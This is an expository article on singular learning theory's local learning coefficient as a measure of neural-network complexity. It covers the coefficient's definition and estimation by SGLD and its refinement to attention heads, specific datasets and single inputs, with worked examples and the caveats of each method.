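# Measuring the complexity of individual inputs and behaviours in neural networks with singular learning theory

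## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it in the 2000s with tools from algebraic geometry. Neural networks are models of this kind, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is the theory's measure of how complex a trained network is. Lau, Furman and colleagues defined the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) and gave a way to estimate it in networks with many millions of parameters.

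Roughly, the LLC measures how much small random changes to a trained network's parameters worsen its predictions. It is low when most changes have little effect, because the network's behaviour then depends on only a few combinations of parameters, and high when almost any change makes the predictions worse.

Much of the interest in the LLC comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Two networks can make equally few errors on a test, one because it has learned a rule and the other because it has memorized the answers. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) hoped that a measure of complexity would help tell such networks apart, and eventually help tell a deceptive model from an honest one. They claimed only that models with different LLCs differ in kind, and models with the same LLC may still do so. Interpretability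 researchers have since adopted the measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists it among the mathematical foundations.

### Weights, loss and singular models

A neural network computes its output from an input and a list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. We write $w$ for the list of weights and $d$ for its length. The training loss $L_n(w)$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples, and the population loss $L(w)$ is the average loss over the distribution those examples came from.

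Different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so that $f(x) = bax$. The settings $(2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ both compute $6x$, as does every other point on the curve $ab = 6$. If the function to be learned is zero everywhere, the solutions are all the points with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, which form two lines that cross at the origin. Large networks have much more of this redundancy. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the function, and a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.

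The Fisher information is a matrix that gives, to second order, how fast a model's predicted probabilities change as its weights move in each direction. A model is regular if no two weight settings give the same predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction at every weight setting. A model that fails either condition is singular. Ordinary linear regression with independent inputs is regular. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) traces singularity to layers and hidden variables, which is why neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models are all singular.

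### The volume law

Suppose that training has stopped at a setting $w^*$ which is a local minimum of the population loss. Draw a ball around $w^*$ in the space of weights, small enough that no point inside it has a lower loss. Now allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where $L(w) - L(w^*) < \varepsilon$. Lowering the tolerance shrinks this volume. Watanabe proved that for an analytic loss (one that agrees with its own Taylor series near every point) the shrinkage always follows the same law as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero:

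$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. The exponent $\lambda$, a positive rational number, is the LLC of the network at $w^*$.

A few small cases show how the exponent behaves.

For a model with one weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss is less than $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The volume is the length of this interval, $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is $1/2$.

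With loss $w^4$, the interval runs from $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, a length of $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 long for $w^2$ and 0.2 for $w^4$. The lower exponent corresponds to a wider interval of weights around the minimum that keep the loss within the tolerance.

Suppose a network with two weights computes $ux_1 + vx_2$ on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The output depends on the weights only through their sum, so if the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to $(u+v)^2$. The weight settings within tolerance form a strip along the line $u + v = 0$. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while its length depends on the ball and not on $\varepsilon$. Its area therefore scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$, the same as for a single weight,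 because the model effectively has only one.

The logarithm in the law appears when valleys of solutions cross. For example, if the correct output of the network $f(x) = bax$ is always zero, its loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero along the crossing lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. With both weights between $-1$ and $1$, the area where $a^2b^2 < \varepsilon$ is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The second term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

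In a regular model with $d$ weights, the loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl. In suitable coordinates it is $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, so the settings within tolerance $\varepsilon$ fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The ball's volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda = d/2$. The bowl's steepness affects the constant $c$ but not the exponent. The LLC generalizes the parameter count in the sense that $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number. Watanabe shows that $\lambda$ is strictly less than $d/2$ if the second-order approximation to the loss is flat in some direction.

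For more complicated losses than these, $\lambda$ can be found using the resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees that some change of coordinates turns any analytic loss, locally, into a product of even powers, and one can read off $\lambda$ from the powers. This is hard to do by hand, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always terminates for polynomials in two variables. Beyond two variables, exact values are known for particular families, such as deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them), but nobody can compute the exact LLC of a transformer this way.

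### In what sense this is complexity

Lau and colleagues explain the exponent by counting bits. The number of bits needed to specify the region of acceptable weights inside the ball is $-\log_2$ of the fraction of the ball it fills. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the region's volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying it takes $\lambda$ more bits. A network with a high LLC needs its weights specified much more precisely for each further gain in accuracy.

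Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a theorem about codes. A sender and a receiver both know the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a rough description of a trained model, then the data encoded using that model. If the architecture can represent the true distribution exactly, there is a code of this type whose total length exceeds the ideal by $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, up to a bounded term. The code gives short descriptions to models that take up a lot of weight space, because a rough description is enough to specify them.

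The LLC depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w = 1$ the output changes in proportion to the change in the weight, and the identity function gets $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $w = 0$ the output changes with the eighth power of the weight and the squared error with the sixteenth, so the lookup table gets $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC, although it is the more complicated function by any ordinary standard. They consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a parameter that mixes two fixed functions, and they conjecture that for neural networks the LLC may track something less dependent on the model. As defined,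 the LLC measures only how precisely the weights of a given architecture must be set for it to do what it does.

### Why counting flat directions is not enough

An older way to measure the breadth of a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of those directions with nonzero curvature. The Hessian of the population loss equals the Fisher information at weights that reproduce the true distribution exactly. Half the rank could serve as a measure of complexity, but it would ignore the flat directions.

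This works for $(u+v)^2$, which is constant along one direction, but fails when a direction is flat to second order and curved at higher order.

| Loss near the minimum | Weights | Rank of Hessian | Half the rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $w^6$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Counting effective parameters from the Hessian gives zero for a model with loss $w^4$. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out that this is absurd, because a model with no effective parameters would have a constant loss. The losses $w^4$ and $w^6$ also have identical Hessians at zero but different exponents, so no formula that uses only the Hessian could give the right exponent for both.

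Using the sizes of the curvatures instead of their number causes other problems. The usual formula takes the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is minus infinity if there is even one flat direction. Adding a small constant to every zero eigenvalue makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the constant. Curvature can also differ between parameters that compute the same function. For example, suppose a model $f(x) = bax$ has to learn the identity function, with loss $(ab-1)^2$. The nonzero curvature is 4 at the solution $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$, but the LLC is $1/2$ at both. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, because such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which can change $c$ but not the exponent.

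The Hessian still constrains $\lambda$. Lucius Bushnaq argues in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024) that if the Hessian has rank $r$, then $\lambda$ lies between $r/2$ and $r/2 + (d-r)/4$. The lower bound was already known. The upper bound holds because, at a minimum, a direction with no second-order term can't have a third-order term by itself either, so its leading term is of fourth order or higher and adds at most $1/4$. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 200,000, $\lambda$ is therefore between 100,000 and 300,000. The gap between the bounds is widest in networks with many flat directions, which trained deep networks have.

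### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Measuring a volume in a space of a million dimensions directly is hopeless. The estimator of Lau and colleagues avoids it by drawing random weights near $w^*$ and looking at their losses. The weights come from the local posterior, a probability distribution that favours low loss and stays close to the trained weights:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

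The inverse temperature $n\beta$ decides how strongly the distribution punishes higher loss. The localization strength $\gamma$ decides how strongly it pulls samples back to $w^*$. In the theory a sharp-edged ball keeps everything local; the Gaussian pull is a stand-in that is much easier to sample with. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the local posterior. In words: take the average loss of the sampled weights, subtract the loss of the trained weights, and multiply by the inverse temperature.

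We can see why this recovers a volume exponent if we ignore $\gamma$ and write $s$ for the rise in loss above the minimum. If the volume within tolerance $s$ grows as $s^\lambda$, the density of weight space at rise $s$ is proportional to $s^{\lambda - 1}$. The posterior multiplies this density by $e^{-n\beta s}$. A standard integral gives the mean of $s$ under the product as $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ leaves $\lambda$. For example, when the loss is $w^2$, the posterior is a Gaussian with variance $1/(2n\beta)$, so the mean of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the estimate is $1/2$, which is the correct exponent.

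The average sampled loss therefore indicates how complex the network is. Around a simple network, a large volume of parameter space has low loss, so a typical sample is almost as good as the trained network. That volume is smaller around a complex network, so a typical sample is noticeably worse.

Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature to $\beta = 1/\log n$, following Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). With 100,000 training examples, $\log n$ is about 11.5 and $n\beta$ is about 8,700, so an LLC of 1,000 would correspond to an average rise in loss of about 0.115.

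That example also shows that the estimator works at a finite tolerance, whereas the LLC is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero. For the loss $0.001w^2 + w^4$, the quadratic term is larger close enough to zero, so the exact LLC is $1/2$. But at $n\beta = 8{,}700$ the samples spread out far enough that the quartic term dominates, and the formula returns about 0.27. A larger $n\beta$ would bring the estimate closer to $1/2$. For a real network, $n\beta$ therefore sets the resolution at which the estimator measures the loss landscape.

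The pull $\gamma$ also distorts the estimate. For the loss $w^2$ the estimate becomes $n\beta/(2n\beta + \gamma)$, which is practically $1/2$ when $\gamma$ is 1 and $n\beta$ is 8,700. For $w^4$ the distortion becomes significant at a much smaller $\gamma$, on the order of $\sqrt{n\beta}$, or about 90 in this example. Too strong a pull therefore affects the flattest directions first, and these are the directions the method is meant to measure.

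### The sampling algorithm

To draw from the local posterior of a large network, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with noise added at each step. If $\eta$ is the step size and $L_B$ is the loss on a minibatch, a small random batch of training examples, the update is

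$$\Delta w = -\tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every weight. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second term moves them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them from settling. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its loss at the current weights.
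3. Apply the update, using the gradient from the same minibatch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some thousands of times.
5. Discard the early readings, average the rest, subtract $L_n(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

One step takes about as much compute as one step of training, because computing the gradient also produces the loss used in step 2. On ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps with minibatches of 2,048 images, $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and kept only the last tenth of each chain.

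Early loss readings must be discarded because the chain starts at the bottom of the basin. The loss climbs for a while before it levels off, and including the climb in the average makes the estimate too low. A step size that is too small also makes the estimate too low, since the chain never gets far enough from $w^*$. A step size that is too large makes the dynamics unstable, and the estimate comes out too high or the numbers overflow. Sometimes the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. This happens when the chain finds weights with a lower loss than $w^*$, usually because training stopped somewhere other than a minimum or because the pull towards $w^*$ was too weak. Lau and colleagues suggest a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, smaller steps and longer chains in the difficult cases.

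They found that the estimates closely matched known exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. For other architectures, exact values are mostly unavailable, and they advise comparing estimates with one another while keeping the sampler's settings fixed.

### What Watanabe proved and what is extrapolation

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It begins with a prior distribution over all settings, reweights each of them by how well it predicted the data, and makes its own predictions by averaging over the result. For this learner Watanabe gives two main results as the number of examples $n$ grows. The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data, is the sum of two terms, up to a remainder that stays bounded. The loss term is $nL_n(w_0)$,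 where $w_0$ is a best setting of the weights, and the complexity term is

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

The second result is that the expected generalization error, the amount by which predictions on new data fall short of the truth, is $\lambda/n$ to leading order if the model can represent the truth. A regular model with $d$ weights has $d/(2n)$ instead, so a singular model can have far more weights than its error would suggest.

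The free energy formula describes a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region of weight space achieves a loss of 0.50 with $\lambda = 10$, and another achieves 0.49 with $\lambda = 100$. The second region's loss term is lower by $0.01n$, but its complexity term is higher by $90\log n$. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the simpler region up to about 104,000 examples, then moves to the more accurate one. Jumps like this are the theoretical reason for using the LLC to mark stages of training.

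Gradient descent, however, follows a single path to one setting of the weights, and no theorem establishes that it must trade loss against $\lambda$ at the same rate, or at all. Lau and colleagues state that the LLC's role in what a model tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it carries over. The definition of the LLC still applies, because the volume law describes the loss landscape and holds however the network reached $w^*$, provided that $w^*$ is a local minimum and the loss is analytic. Both conditions can fail, since training often stops short of a minimum and many networks use ReLU units, whose kink at zero can make the loss non-analytic.

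The estimator requires more assumptions than the definition. Its justification relies on the free energy, and therefore on a technical condition called relatively finite variance, which holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that replacing the sharp-edged ball with a Gaussian prior leaves the exponent unchanged. The theorems also concern the limit of infinite data, and Watanabe remarks that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and sets out to replace its asymptotic results with bounds that hold for finite samples.

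For a network trained by gradient descent, $\hat\lambda$ is still a well-defined measurement of how much the loss rises under a particular kind of disturbance. The claims that this measurement equals the exponent in the volume law and that the exponent governs what the network learned each need their own evidence.

### One number for a whole model

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would be a single number for all the weights and all the data. A language model may close brackets using a short general rule, recite a licence text from memory, and answer one rare prompt using a process it uses nowhere else. All three contribute to $\lambda$, but we cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone how much each contributes.

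There is some reason to think the total LLC could be split into parts. If the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate sets of weights, the exponents of those terms add, by a rule in Watanabe's review. The LLC also depends on the data. The network $ux_1 + vx_2$ had $\lambda = 1/2$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal. When they vary independently, its loss is proportional to $u^2 + v^2$ and its LLC is 1, although the weights and the minimum are the same. Since the loss is an average over examples, $\hat\lambda$ is also an average, to which each example contributes its own rise in loss.

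But the parts of a real network share weights, so the addition rule does not apply directly, and the rise in loss on a single example is not the scaling exponent of any volume. Can the LLC be broken down by component, behaviour or input and still measure complexity? If so, would the pieces show which outputs depend on memorized, anomalous or deceptive computation?

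## Measuring the complexity of one component or one behaviour

The refined LLC applies the same measurement to part of a network, part of its data, or both. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* to study attention heads. Attention heads are components of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is making its prediction.

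### Restricting the weights and the data

To restrict the weights, we split the list $w$ into the weights of one component, $w_C$, and all the others, $w_R$. We hold $w_R$ at its trained values $w_R^*$ and vary only $w_C$. To restrict the data, we choose a distribution $q'$ and replace the training loss with the loss on that distribution, $L'$. We specify a behaviour only through this choice of data. For example, $q'$ might be a distribution over computer code, or over text in which the next token is a closing bracket.

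Let $V_{C,q'}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the settings of $w_C$ near $w_C^*$ for which $L'(w_C, w_R^*) - L'(w^*) < \varepsilon$. The refined LLC, $\lambda(C, q')$, is the exponent in the volume law for $V_{C,q'}(\varepsilon)$.

Varying one component on the training data gives the weight-refined LLC, and varying all the weights on chosen data gives the data-refined LLC. The estimator changes in the same two places. The local posterior covers only the component's weights,

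$$p(w_C) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L'_n(w_C, w_R^*) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_C - w_C^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and the estimate is the scaled rise in the loss on the chosen data:

$$\hat\lambda(C,q') = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,L'_n(w_C, w_R^*) - L'_n(w^*)\right)$$

In practice SGLD updates only the component's weights and draws its minibatches from $q'$. Every combination of component and dataset needs its own sampling run.

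### When the trained weights are not a minimum

If the trained weights $w^*$ are a local minimum of the training loss, they remain one when some of the weights are frozen, because freezing only restricts the directions in which the weights can move. However, they may not be a local minimum of the loss on different data. For example, a small change to the weights of a model trained on general text could usually improve its predictions on code slightly, so the loss on code decreases in some direction from $w^*$. The refined LLC is then undefined, because every neighbourhood of $w^*$ contains weights with a lower loss on code.

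The estimator still produces a number when sampling starts away from the minimum, but that number can be badly wrong. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) derive a formula for the estimate for a single weight with loss $\tfrac12(w-b)^2$, when sampling starts at $w = 0$ instead of at the minimum $b$. At $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, the settings Wang and colleagues used, the formula gives about $0.065 - 3.66b^2$, which is negative when the minimum is more than about 0.13 from the starting point.

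One remedy is to strengthen the pull towards $w^*$ by increasing $\gamma$. Researchers who track the LLC during training do this and report stable estimates when $\gamma$ is large enough, though a stable estimate need not be a volume exponent. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a theoretical reason to expect sensible estimates. They argue that the estimator is insensitive to weak patterns in the data, so it measures the loss landscape of a simplified data distribution. Weights that are not quite a minimum for the real distribution may still give a reliable estimate for the simplified one.

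Another remedy is to change the loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs of the altered network, $f_w(x)$, with those of the trained network on the same inputs:

$$L_B(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert f_w(x) - f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2$$

The behavioural loss is zero at $w^*$ and never negative, so the trained weights minimise it on any dataset. Ji and colleagues define the same kind of loss for language models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Using a behavioural loss changes what the LLC measures. Correcting one of the model's mistakes raises this loss, so the LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

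### From stages of training to single heads

Before the refined LLC, researchers followed the LLC of whole models through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They divided its training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a set of heads that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, the model predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500,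 which suggests that something in the model became simpler, but the researchers could not tell what from a single LLC curve for all the weights.

Wang and colleagues went back to the same model, which has eight heads in each layer and no MLP layers, and estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 heads over some 50,000 steps of training. To check the results they needed an independent account of what each head did. They took a head's output and replaced it with its average over the dataset, a technique called mean ablation, and looked for the 1,000 predictions in 100,000 text samples that suffered most. A program then tested whether each of these predictions fitted a known pattern:

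- a repeat of something earlier in the text (induction);
- the closing half of a pair, such as a bracket, a quotation mark or the "nor" of "neither … nor";
- a common combination with a gap in it, such as "prevent … from" (a skip n-gram);
- a common unbroken run of tokens (an n-gram).

Wang and colleagues labelled each head by the pattern that explained most of its predictions and checked the labels by reading examples. They found two induction heads, two heads that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token, and eleven "multigram" heads, which handle n-grams, skip n-grams and closing pairs. One of the eleven almost exclusively matched brackets, with closing pairs explaining 98% of the predictions that depended on it.

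The heads' LLC curves started out similar and separated during training. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves with a standard algorithm, the clusters matched the types of head. In the second layer, the induction heads and the bracket matcher, which follow short rules, ended with low values. The heads that had memorized n-grams and skip n-grams ended higher, and a head's final value tended to rise with the number of distinct patterns it had stored.

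Measuring the LLC on different data revealed differences between heads that the training data had hidden. Code repeats variable names and syntax constantly, and it contains few of the phrases common in English prose. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted, correctly, that induction heads would have higher LLCs on code from GitHub than on the training data, and that multigram heads would have lower ones. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the training data, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Ablating that head hurt predictions most on repeated sequences full of punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had partly specialized in code. The LLC curves on code also showed that it had formed several thousand steps after the other.

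Wang and colleagues also measured the LLC using the predictions of a smaller, one-layer transformer as the data. A one-layer model can learn only simple multigrams, so this LLC reflects how much each head is involved in those. The values for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall at about step 6,500, although ablation suggested that these heads handled multigrams throughout training. They suspected that the heads had shifted to supporting the second layer. One head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" at step 8,500, but by the end of training it helped with brackets instead. To confirm the link, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads but let the ablation affect only the bracket matcher in the second layer. At the end of training, this worsened predictions of nested brackets and had little effect on unnested ones.

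Three more training runs gave similar curves, and clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over, with a few heads misplaced. However, Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and all four runs used the same small architecture. A more serious problem is that a simpler score, which measures how important a head is, put the heads in nearly the same final order as the LLC did. This score is how much the loss rises when a head's output is swapped for its output on a different text. The study is good evidence that the refined LLC separates known types of head, but it doesn't show whether complexity is what separates them.

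### Constraint, description length and difficulty

Whether the LLC measures a component's complexity depends on what complexity means. Taken literally, the LLC measures how constrained the component's weights are. Ji and colleagues prove that if these weights affect the model's predictions in $r$ independent ways, and $r$ is the same everywhere near the trained weights, then the component's LLC is $r/2$. This doesn't measure how important the component is. In one of their examples, a model's output has a mean of $s\theta$ and a variance of 1, with a trained weight of $\theta = 1$. The LLC is $1/2$ for every positive value of $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by a KL divergence of $s^2/2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. An attention head could therefore be indispensable and still have a very low LLC.

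Estimates do not keep the two so far apart. For a quadratic loss whose curvatures are $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}$$

A direction adds close to $1/2$ to the estimate only if its curvature is far above $\gamma/n\beta$. At the settings Wang and colleagues used, that ratio is $200/30$, or about 7. A direction with a curvature of 7 adds about 0.25, and one with a curvature of 0.7 adds about 0.05. Strengthening a head's effect on the output without changing which directions matter increases all these curvatures, so the estimate rises even though the head has no new constraints. This may partly explain why the LLC and the ablation score rank the heads so similarly.

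A second meaning of complexity is description length. For a component, this would be the number of bits needed to specify its weights to someone who already has the rest of the network. The coding theorem of Urdshals and colleagues and their experimental test of it apply to whole models rather than to single components. They measured how far they could compress Pythia models, a family of open language models, before the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models of up to 6.9 billion weights could generally be compressed less when their estimated LLC was higher. This relation was linear over much of training when the compression method was to store each weight with fewer bits. For single heads, the closest evidence is the count of stored n-grams, since a longer list needs a longer description.

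The difficulty of a task is also distinct from how tightly it constrains a model's weights. The next digit of a random number can't be predicted better than chance, but a model only has to give all ten digits equal probability. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) treats difficulty as the degree of the polynomial a model must fit, and reports estimated LLCs below the theoretical values. A polynomial of higher degree has more coefficients to fit, so difficulty and constraint rise together in that experiment, and we can't tell from it which of them the LLC tracks. The same ambiguity affects a result from Wang and colleagues, whose whole model had its highest LLC on abstracts of mathematics papers, followed by computer science, physics and economics. These LLCs measure how strongly one small model's loss on those abstracts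 depends on the exact values of its weights, so they don't establish a ranking of the fields by difficulty.

### Components that overlap or back each other up

The LLCs of a model's components generally don't add up to the LLC of the model, so we can't treat them as shares of it. In the table, $u$ and $v$ are two components with one weight each, both trained to zero. Three of the rows adapt examples by Ji and colleagues.

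| Loss near the trained weights | LLC of $u$ alone | LLC of $v$ alone | Sum | LLC of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(u^2+v)^2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The values add for $u^2 + v^2$ because each component is constrained independently of the other. With $(u+v)^2$, both components contribute to the same output, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Freezing either component prevents this cancellation, so the sum counts a single constraint twice.

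The last row describes a true backup. Suppose the output is $a + b - ab$ and both components are trained to 1. The output stays at 1 if either component fails, but drops to 0 if both do. Writing $u = a - 1$ and $v = b - 1$ turns the squared error into $u^2v^2$. As long as one component stays at 1, the other can take any value without raising the error, so each has a weight-refined LLC of zero. Ablating them one at a time would also show no effect. A measurement must vary both components together to detect their shared function.

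Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss the joint estimate is never higher than the sum of the separate estimates. This rule does not apply to the backup example, because its loss has no quadratic part. They also compared component estimates in Pythia-1B with a circuit they had identified by intervention. In the same model, the joint estimate for the eight first-layer heads was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates.

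Estimates can fail to add even when the exact values do. For example, a network might compute $ux_1 + vx_2$, where the correct output is zero and the two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The exact LLCs are $1/2$ for each weight and 1 for the pair, because the inputs are not quite identical. But with $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 10$, the formula for quadratic losses gives 0.50 for each weight alone and 0.83 for the pair, because the inputs are nearly indistinguishable at that resolution.

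Bushnaq and colleagues ask when such sums are valid in a larger network. If two modules take separate inputs, produce separate outputs and exchange no information, the free directions in one don't affect those in the other, and the counts add. If the first module passes some of its internal values to the second, this independence is guaranteed only for changes that don't alter those values. In a transformer, every head adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so there is little reason to expect the counts to add exactly.

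### Components with several jobs and behaviours with mixed data

Data refinement has a similar problem when one component serves several behaviours, because the LLC on each behaviour doesn't show whether they depend on the same weights. For example, a head in a model that closes brackets and continues lists might have two weights, $p$ and $q$. If brackets depend only on $p$ and lists only on $q$, the head has an LLC of $1/2$ on each behaviour. It also has an LLC of $1/2$ on each if both depend only on $p$. The LLC differs between the two cases only on a dataset that contains both behaviours, where it is 1 if the weights are separate and $1/2$ if the behaviours share a weight. Two heads with high LLCs on the same behaviour may also be computing the same thing or different things.

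The choice of data also matters when a behaviour includes easy and hard cases. Suppose the easy cases depend on a weight $u$, the hard ones depend on another weight $v$, and a fraction $h$ of the data is hard, so that the loss is $(1-h)u^2 + hv^2$. The exact LLC is 1 for any mixture of the two. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss is the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions, changing the proportions of the inputs by a bounded factor does not change the exact LLC. But the estimate does change. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 10$, it is 0.99 when half the cases are hard, but 0.58 when one in a thousand is, because the hard cases then contribute very little to it.

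Chen and Murfet describe this insensitivity, and a larger $n\beta$ would make the estimate more sensitive to the rare cases. An estimate for "closing brackets" may therefore reflect very little about deeply nested brackets if the dataset contains only a handful of them. The estimate also depends on how the loss is averaged. When only the brackets count towards the loss, averaging over every token in a text makes all the curvatures smaller than averaging over the brackets alone, which lowers the estimate without any change in the model or the behaviour.

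The refined LLC cannot detect some differences between datasets at any setting, because it uses only the average loss. Suppose half the inputs in one dataset have a loss of $2u^2$ and the other half a loss of $2v^2$, while every input in a second dataset has a loss of $u^2 + v^2$. Each input relies on a single weight in the first dataset and on both weights in the second, but the average loss is $u^2 + v^2$ in both, so the refined LLC is identical. To tell the datasets apart, we would have to record separately how the loss on each input rises.

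## Measuring the complexity of a single input

The average loss is computed from the losses on individual inputs, so recording each input's loss separately takes little extra work. In *Interpreting Complexity*, Maxwell Adam (2025) kept these individual losses during sampling and turned each input's record into a score, the per-sample LLC. Adam reasoned that a complicated computation needs many weights set precisely, so small changes to the weights should break it more easily than a simple one. If so, the amount an input's loss rises when the weights change would indicate how complicated the network's computation on that input is. Adam expected memorized answers to score highest.

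### From the average loss to individual losses

Write $\ell(x; w)$ for the loss on input $x$ at weights $w$, so that $L_n(w)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the $n$ inputs in the dataset. The per-sample LLC is

$$\hat\lambda(x) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x; w) - \ell(x; w^*)\right)$$

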